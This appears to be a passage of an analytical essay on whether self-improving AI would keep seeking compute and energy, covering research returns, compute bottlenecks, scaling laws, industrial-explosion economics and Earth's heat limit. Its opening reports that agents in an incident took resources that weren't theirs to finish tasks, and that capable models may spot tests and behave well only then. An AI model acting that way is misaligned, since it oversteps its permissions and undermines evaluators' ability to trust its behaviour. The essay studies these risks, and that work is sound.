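The low rates in these tests are only modestly reassuring. Seven models shared the 2,800 tasks in *SysAdmin*, so each did about 400. If a model seeks power in none of 400 independent tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, it would seek power about 7,500 times in a million tasks. More capable models may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it, which would make a low rate less informative.

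Most of these tasks were also short. By Omohundro's reasoning, an agent that finishes in 25 steps has little reason to invest in its own abilities, so its restraint doesn't show that an agent working for a year would be restrained too. But these tests don't support the theory either, because it predicts little compute-seeking in the situations that researchers have mostly studied.

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". The attack showed that large numbers of agents will take things that don't belong to them when they think it will help with an assigned task. If agents needed more computing power for a future task and could get it by breaking the rules, the same reasoning might lead them to take it, though they might stop once they had enough to finish.

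An experiment could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could give agents several unrelated goals and weeks to work on them, and offer more compute than any of the goals required. They could vary how useful the extra compute was, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their shortcuts. Agents that took extra compute only when they needed it to finish would give little reason to expect a Dyson swarm. It would be more worrying if they kept taking it after they had enough to achieve every goal.

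## Whether more computing power keeps buying more intelligence

More processors would have been of little use to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a system working on its own design could use them to find improvements, each of which would let it do more with the same compute. The projection that a system would seek a star's energy holds only if extra compute keeps adding ability for a very long time. If those gains stopped early, a system would have much less reason to collect more compute.

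### From Good's argument to a rate of return

Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it might not, because improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The outcome depends on whether the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

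Economists express the returns to software research as a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the useful work a system gets out of a given amount of compute, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far. If doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice, so r is 2.

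If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. If researchers have already done 100 units of work and the AI workforce does 100 units a year, doubling the total takes 12 months. Doubling it again takes another 200 units. If r is 2, the software is now four times as efficient, so the workforce does 400 units a year and needs only six months. If r is 0.5, the workforce does only 141 units a year and needs 17 months.

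| Doubling of research effort | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 12 | 34 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 12 | 48 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one, so progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. (In the table, the workforce grows only at the end of each doubling, which simplifies the arithmetic without changing the pattern.) When r is 2, the total time never exceeds 24 months, so the formula implies infinitely good software within two years.

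That can't happen, so r has to fall at some point. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that r falls steadily as software approaches a limit, which they guess is between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of the first system able to automate all AI research. If r starts at 1.2, their median estimate, and reaches zero after a 10¹⁰-fold improvement (about 33 doublings), it drops below 1 after about a sixth of those doublings, when software is about 45 times as efficient as at the start. Software would keep improving after that, but more and more slowly.

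Even before r drops below 1, progress accelerates slowly. Davidson and Houlden's full formula also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and for thinking being of limited help without more experiments. With their median assumptions, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last. Most of the speed comes from the start, when the AI workforce takes over and software progress becomes about eight times as fast. They think there is about a 60% chance that software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

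### How large r is

Davidson and Houlden reach their estimate of 1.2 in several steps. They start with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the research workforce. They double this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have larger machines to invent algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen.

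The conclusion could reverse if the original figure were multiplied by slightly less than two. Doubling it is a compromise between experiments on small AI models, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, the boundary between speeding up and fading.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several, including one based on chess by Erdil and colleagues and one based on language models by Ho and Whitfill. Tadepalli bases his own estimate mainly on the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance.

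| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Tadepalli also argues that efficiency isn't enough for an explosion, and that the range of tasks AI can do must grow fast enough too. Models based on r alone treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. But some tasks may be beyond an AI system however many copies of it are running. If people still have to do those tasks, the rest of the work has to wait for them.

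To measure that range, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This is easily fast enough for an explosion, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of his 200,000 simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only combine uncertain estimates from the past. He also infers the spread of research tasks from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and choosing a promising research direction may not resemble a longer version of any of them.

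### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a laboratory had ten times as many researchers and the same chips, each would have a tenth of the compute. They might waste fewer experiments by planning more carefully, but past some point they would be waiting for results.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, based on how much more of an input a firm uses, relative to the other, when that input becomes relatively cheaper. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed eventually achieves almost nothing. If research labour and compute matter equally to begin with, unlimited labour on fixed hardware can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

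| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers an estimate from American manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.7. If researchers could replace computing power no more easily than that, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make AI research only about six times as fast without more computing power. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

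Davidson doubts that evidence from factories applies to AI research. Studies of manufacturing measure what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become much cleverer or think faster. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics answer that the important experiments are close in size to the largest models, and that these still need just as much computing power. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. But the total supply of chips was also growing quickly in those years, so we can't tell from them how research would fare if that supply stopped growing.

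His best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which would let software improve a long way before the bottleneck limited it. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, meaning that compute and labour replace each other easily. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments the companies could afford at the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but this estimate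 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that no amount of thinking could replace an experiment.

The results conflict because computation became cheaper while the largest experiments became more expensive. A software explosion is plausible under the first estimate. Under the second, it would require each improvement to contribute so much to further improvements that a constant number of human researchers could also start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

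The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results wouldn't change, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could badly distort the second estimate.

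### Why a bottleneck makes hardware more attractive

People often cite the compute bottleneck as a reason to doubt dramatic predictions about AI. It is a good reason to doubt that software alone could produce an explosion, but it strengthens the motive to gather more chips. Imagine a system that has increased its research labour tenfold on fixed hardware, and is deciding what to double next:

| Substitution between labour and compute | Gain in research speed from doubling labour again | Gain from doubling compute |
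|---|---|---|
| Difficult (σ = 0.5) | 5% | 83% |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 41% | 41% |
| Perfect | 91% | 9% |

These figures again give labour and compute equal weight at the start. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, experiments become a bottleneck, and the system soon gains far more from new hardware than from further thinking. The stronger the bottleneck, the sooner this happens. A system with no bottleneck could go much further on the chips it already had.

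It would still have some use for more chips, because its AI researchers would also run on them. The "compute" column counts only the benefit for experiments, so it understates the value of new hardware to such a system.

Better algorithms can create a need for more hardware. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that recent algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, a model's ability might equal its training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the compute and the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising only the quality of the algorithms to 100 changes nothing, but if compute also reaches 100, ability rises to 10,000. Researchers may have found such algorithms only because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have looked for others if hardware had been fixed.

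In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore distinguish a feedback loop in software from loops in which AI improves chip technology or produces more chips. The hardware loops are slower because they require physical construction, and how far they could go depends on how fast industry can grow. Software progress already helps pay for more chips, because better models earn more revenue and attract more investment. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022.

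### What 44 more doublings would buy

None of this shows how much ability a given amount of compute provides. To estimate that, AI companies rely on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that predict a model's error from its size and the data and compute used to train it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the basic scaling law for language models is still Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022.

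The error in the Chinchilla formula measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Some of it is unavoidable, because nobody can always guess what a writer will put next. The avoidable part is roughly proportional to compute^(−0.15) if the model and its training data grow together, so doubling the compute cuts the avoidable error by about 10%.

Human energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. If training compute doubled that many times, the avoidable error would fall to about 1% of its present level, assuming an exponent of 0.15. A later analysis of the same data by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an exponent nearer 0.18, which would leave about 0.4%.

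Most of a good model's error is already unavoidable, so cutting the avoidable part by 99% reduces the total by much less. If the unavoidable part is 1.69, as in the original formula, and the avoidable part is 0.20, then 44 doublings would lower the total from 1.89 to about 1.69, or by roughly 10%.

The calculation also applies the formula far beyond the range of any experiment. Chinchilla's recipe increases the model and its data by about the same factor, so 44 doublings of compute would mean about 22 doublings of data, or four million times as much text as today's largest models learn from. People haven't written nearly that much. A system would have to generate data itself or learn by trial and error, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies have published little about how trial-and-error learning scales.

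Prediction error is a poor measure of what a system can do, because a small change in it can greatly change how often the system completes long tasks. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance of a mistake fell to 0.1%, it would complete the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. Nobody has a reliable way to convert prediction error into mistakes per step, so we can't use the scaling law to predict which tasks a star-sized computer could do.

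A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rises by about 4.5 points each time compute doubles. If that continued, 44 doublings would add nearly 200 points. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points, so the gain would equal about twelve more advances of that size.

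Each doubling of compute adds the same 4.5 points on the index but takes about as much additional compute as all the earlier doublings combined. If chip efficiency stayed fixed, the final doubling, to the Sun's full output, would take half of that output. Whether that doubling would be worthwhile depends on what a system could do with 4.5 more points at that level, which the index doesn't measure.

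### Thorstad's objections to an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad also disputes the view that self-improving machines would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed humans. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, bottlenecks to slow progress, and physical limits to end the growth of hardware. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in what computers can do.

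The computer chip is one of his examples of ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But r already takes this increase into account. Over roughly four decades, the research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, so r was about 5. Chips didn't set off an explosion, because people did the research and the number of people grew slowly. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, an r of 5 would have been more than enough to set one off.

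Thorstad could fairly answer that chips are an unusually successful technology. Davidson and Houlden agree that returns diminish faster in most fields than in software, and lower their estimate for that reason.

Whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale. Models have gained a fairly steady number of points on the Epoch index for each doubling of compute, but models released over the same years have improved exponentially on METR's time horizon. Neither scale is the natural unit of intelligence, so a straight line on one of them doesn't show that returns are poor. Returns are better judged by what each gain lets a system do, which in AI research means how much it speeds up the next gain.

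His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer because estimates of σ disagree so much. Physical limits will eventually end the process, and signal delays in a very large computer could make distant parts less useful to one another. But a limit at 10¹⁶ times today's efficiency would not be an obstacle for a long time.

Even if Thorstad is right about the singularity, the projection could still be correct. It requires only that more compute remain worth having, not that intelligence grow at an accelerating rate. A system that improved slowly, and only by adding hardware, could still eventually want a star's output, though that might take centuries.

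### The feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used recent data to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. By their figures, raising a model by one point on the Epoch index takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which take about 15% more research to develop. The loop therefore sustains itself only if that extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

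Cunningham and colleagues then compared this with reports from Anthropic's engineers, who said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained at most 16 points since early 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and that the gain in engineers' productivity is larger than the gain in research as a whole, which also depends on compute.

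That suggests the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but the result could change. The gain per point is probably rising, since a better coding assistant helps with more of the job. In a METR (2026) note on the project, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

An acceleration might also be narrow or brief. AI systems improve fastest at tasks with a clear test of success, such as making a program run faster. If training had two stages that used equal resources, and AI cut one stage's use to zero, the whole process would only be twice as efficient, and the other stage would then limit further gains. Similarly, AI could improve quickly at optimising code without improving as much at scientific judgement or most other work.

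The companies' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the release of its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues note that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, since a longer program isn't necessarily better.

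Anthropic has since tried to measure more directly how much of its research is automated. Tadepalli describes how it divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how automated each was. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In September 2026, it reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It has also said that it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI.

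These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the pace would require AI to do half the work instantly. A large rise in automation can therefore have a modest effect at first and a much larger one later, as people's share of the work shrinks.

As AI becomes more useful for research, it is also using more compute. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find out how large that share had become, but the growth fits the idea that as AI gets better at research, its owners have more reason to give it chips.

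## How fast energy production could grow on Earth

AI systems short of hardware need more chips, which require factories and power stations. These take far longer to build than software takes to copy. World energy use has doubled only about five times since 1800, but some researchers think it could double every year, or faster, once machines can do all the work of building more machines. They call this an industrial explosion. If they are right, energy use could reach the planet's limits within a decade or two instead of centuries.

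### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. A welder might wear a phone with a camera and get advice on each joint. Forethought guesses that such advice could double the average worker's output, that better-run firms could triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

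In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A large group of factories could together make every part needed for more robots and factories, though no single robot would copy itself. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that it could double in about a year if AI controlled robots as well as people control their own bodies.

It reaches that figure in two ways. American manufacturers use physical capital worth about twice their annual output, so they could duplicate it in about two years if they made only more capital. Better management by AI might halve that. The other estimate assumes a $100,000 robot that works day and night at twice the pace of an average worker. It would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But new factories are also needed, and building them quickly costs more, so Forethought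 lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would do the design and management that account for part of a robot's price.

Later doublings could come faster, since most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. As with software, the speed-up can't continue indefinitely.

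The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can usually copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought estimates that robots could eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly. But this estimate is much weaker than the one for robot factories, because flies don't have to make steel or computer chips and nobody has built the machines this stage requires.

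### What an economy without workers could do

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates the second stage more carefully in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He asks how fast the economy could copy itself if AI could do all human work, using robots where necessary, but no other technology improved.

His method relies on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. Other tables record how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly that equipment wears out.

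The calculation is simplest for an economy with only one product, a machine that makes more machines. If each machine makes 0.9 new ones a year and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 per year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by 0.8, or about 0.87 years. A real economy has many products, and extra lathes don't help a factory that lacks steel. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries in which everything grows together at the fastest possible rate.

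*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer technical series, adds the complications one at a time. These are the results if factories run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 |
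| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| New buildings and equipment take time to start work | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling times in the table because Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 and can do the work of someone paid $30 an hour. A robot working nearly all the time would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much compute, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

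Today's economy can't grow like this because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and there would be no one to staff new factories. It also makes too little machinery and primary metal. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery has 16 times its present share of output and primary metals have 11 times theirs. Binder therefore expects a slow start. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

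He also thinks the estimate of one year is too cautious, because companies designed today's factories around expensive human workers. Robots don't need offices, and in a fast-growing economy it makes sense to build cheap equipment that wears out quickly. Some old methods would also become attractive again when labour is almost free. For example, a steel mill from 1947 used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. With changes like these, *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

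Other economists accept the basic mechanism. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then reproduce themselves. The disagreement is mostly about whether full automation will happen. Binder himself says that current systems aren't close to it and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

### Energy payback time

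A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and yields 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. If the owner uses all the energy to make more panels, the stock grows by at most a tenth a day and doubles in about seven days at the fastest (10 × ln 2). The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels start helping to make others before the first ones have produced the energy used to build them.

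An economy that runs on such panels cannot keep growing faster than this, even if nothing else limits its growth. In practice it would grow more slowly, because some of the energy has to go to uses other than making panels. If half of the energy ran computers, the number of panels would take 14 days to double.

Real panels are far slower. A silicon panel in a large solar farm takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so a solar economy could double in eight months at best. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman said that thin panels in equatorial deserts could manage about two-thirds of a year, and further progress could bring the doubling time down to about a month.

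As a possible example of such progress, Binder describes a solar panel made of plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. It would weigh about 100 grams per square metre. Its two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light, would each be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The panel would need to last only a year, compared with 25 years for ordinary panels, because an economy that doubles every few weeks would soon have so many newer panels that losing the old ones would hardly matter.

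A square metre of this film would take about 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts, or about 3.5 MJ a day, so it would generate the energy used to make it in 1.2 days. Supplying factories at night or across a continent would also require batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line. With these included, the whole system would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it.

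Then there are the factories. Normally a smelter's own energy cost is spread thinly over decades of production. But when the economy doubles every few weeks, most smelters are new and have produced very little. Binder finds that the total payback time in days is roughly

10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Growth can be no faster than one divided by the payback time, so g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1, which gives g ≈ 0.054. The system then doubles in about 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days, and slower deliveries could stretch it to about a month.

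Nobody has built the system. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but no company makes them at the scale required. Binder's design needs large rolls of them to reach about 25% and survive a year outdoors. His iron-air batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. He designed the system with help from an AI model, which also estimated the size of each factory and how long it would take to build. Small errors in many of these guesses might cancel out, but a part that wore out early would have to be replaced repeatedly. If the film lasted only a week, replacing it would use about a sixth of the energy it produced.

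Even if all of it worked, the rest of the economy might not keep up. Chips and robots have longer supply chains than panels, and their doubling times are harder to work out from physics. In one version of Binder's model based on today's production methods, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. So although the 16-day figure shows that energy needn't prevent very fast growth, it isn't a forecast for the economy.

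### What could slow it down

*Materials.* As ores get poorer, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two or three times as much equipment per tonne. This hardly affects his results, since mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is scarcer, and a fourfold expansion would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

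His thin panels would also face shortages. A system producing 10¹⁴ watts, about five times present human energy use, would need more iodine and caesium than miners could extract from known reserves. But iodine can also be extracted from seawater, and other panel designs could avoid caesium. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Electronics makers would use less gold long before costs rose that far, but a material used in small amounts can matter more than one would expect from its current price.

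An automated economy might still need people for a few essential jobs that machines can't do. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such jobs weak links. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 had they automated no new tasks in that time, even if their machines had kept improving.

Binder replies that workers could move from the automated jobs to the remaining ones. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. But this assumes that everyone can learn the remaining task, which is plausible for inspecting welds but much less plausible for designing chip factories.

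Economists often point out that computers have become billions of times cheaper without making the economy grow faster. Shulman answers that computers could do only a small part of the work, so once arithmetic was almost free, more of it added little because people still had to do everything else. He estimates that doubling the world's compute has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, and he expects that fraction to rise towards one as AI learns to do more jobs. This explains why past growth is a poor guide to an automated economy, but it doesn't show when, or whether, AI will be able to do the other jobs.

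He gives a similar answer to people who think intelligence has steeply diminishing returns. He told 80,000 Hours that a trillion times more computing might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so, because weather is chaotic. But a country with twice as many workers and factories can usually produce about twice as much, even if the workers are no cleverer. His argument for growth depends only on having more machines that work as well as skilled people.

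According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, a company can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but a high-voltage line routinely takes seven to ten years or more, including permits and lawsuits. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive.

A simple formula shows how much such delays matter. If capital would grow at rate a without any delay, and each new piece waits L years before it starts work, the growth rate g satisfies

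g = a × e^(−gL)

If a is 0.79 and there is a seven-year wait for everything, g falls to about 0.2, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 3.5 years. The economy would grow by about 22% a year, far faster than any large economy grows today but below the usual threshold for explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, sets that threshold at 30% a year.

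Shulman and Binder expect some governments to remove the delays. Dubai and many Chinese cities grew very quickly because their governments allowed it, and a country that let the robots build could become many times richer than its neighbours. Rivalry would push other countries to follow. The argument is stronger for permits than for physical waits, because a government can approve a power line in a day but can't make concrete set or a furnace warm up much faster.

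*Slow adoption.* "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, because companies, workers and laws adapt slowly even after a technology works. Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that hiring an AI worker would be more like hiring a person than adopting the car. Binder is probably right about a system that can do any job. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits better if AI systems remain good at some tasks and unreliable at others, because companies would have to reorganise their work around each system's weaknesses.

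*Demand.* One reader of Binder's series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Growth beyond that would need demand for something else, such as weapons, monuments or more compute. Another reader replied that there is no limit to the resources an arms race can use. That is a possible source of demand, but the first reader pointed out that it assumes a particular kind of future, not just more of today's economics.

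Most of these objections question whether the world will ever meet Binder's assumptions, and none shows a mistake in his arithmetic. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warns against being very confident either way.

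### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first runs a car, a furnace or a computer. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. When its temperature is steady, it radiates the same amount. Since radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, T, adding a fraction f to the heat the Earth absorbs changes its temperature to

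T × (1 + f)^(1/4) ≈ T × (1 + f/4)

The approximation works well when f is small, so an extra 1% of heat raises the temperature by about 0.25%. The Earth radiates to space as if it were at 255 kelvin, which gives a rise of 0.64 K. Using the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, gives 0.72 K.

These figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. An extra 1% is about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3 K. If waste heat had the same effect per watt, an extra 1% would eventually cause nearly 2 K of warming, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

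One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 60 times what people use now. Since log₂ 60 is 5.9, energy use would reach that level after about six doublings. When that would happen depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Time for six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 420 years |
| Automated economy, seven-year delays | 3.5 years | 21 years |
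| Automated economy, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 10 years |
| Automated economy, nearly all output reinvested | 1 year | 6 years |
| Binder's solar design | 16 days | 3 months |

The table assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, and it leaves out the slow start, which would add several years to the faster cases. If energy use grows by 1% a year, waste heat won't become a problem for centuries, but in an industrial explosion it could become serious within a working lifetime of the first robot factories opening.

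The amount of heat added to the Earth also depends on the energy source. A fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it gives off about two watts of waste heat for each watt of electricity. The electricity also becomes heat when someone uses it, which brings the total to about three watts. All of this heat is new to the Earth's surface, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the uranium. A fusion plant that boiled water to drive turbines would add about as much.

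A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than whatever it covers. Suppose a panel reflects 5% of the light and turns 20% into electricity. On pale desert that reflects 35%, it absorbs an extra 30% of the light, which is 1.5 watts of new heat for each watt of electricity. On darker land that reflects 15%, it adds only 0.5 watts. (This ignores the part of the reflected light that the air would have absorbed on its way out.)

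By these figures, an extra 1% of heat would allow 4 × 10¹⁴ watts of electricity from fission, 8 × 10¹⁴ from panels on pale desert, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ from panels on darker land. The last is six times what fission could supply, or about two and a half more doublings. But land would then be in short supply, because at 40 watts per square metre the panels would cover 60 million square kilometres, or about 40% of the world's land, including most of its farms and forests.

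People might also accept more warming. Each further doubling of waste heat roughly doubles the rise in temperature, so nine doublings from today's level would add more than 5 K before feedbacks. Shulman estimates that the Earth could sustain about a million watts per person, or 8 × 10¹⁵ watts for eight billion people. If that energy came from fusion, it would warm the planet by 4 to 5 K before feedbacks. His figure is easier to defend if most of the energy comes from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but even then the land could not hold enough panels of Binder's type.

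Nothing would force growth to stop at any of these levels, because machines can work at temperatures that would kill crops. Each country would also have reason to leave restraint to others, since the heat from its factories would warm every country. Shulman suggests that governments might agree on quotas for heat, as they have tried to do for carbon. A quota would limit power use, but computing could keep growing under it as chips became more efficient. Owners who also wanted more energy would have reason to build in space, with 38 of the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's full output still to come.

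## Building a Dyson swarm from Mercury, and what it would leave for Earth

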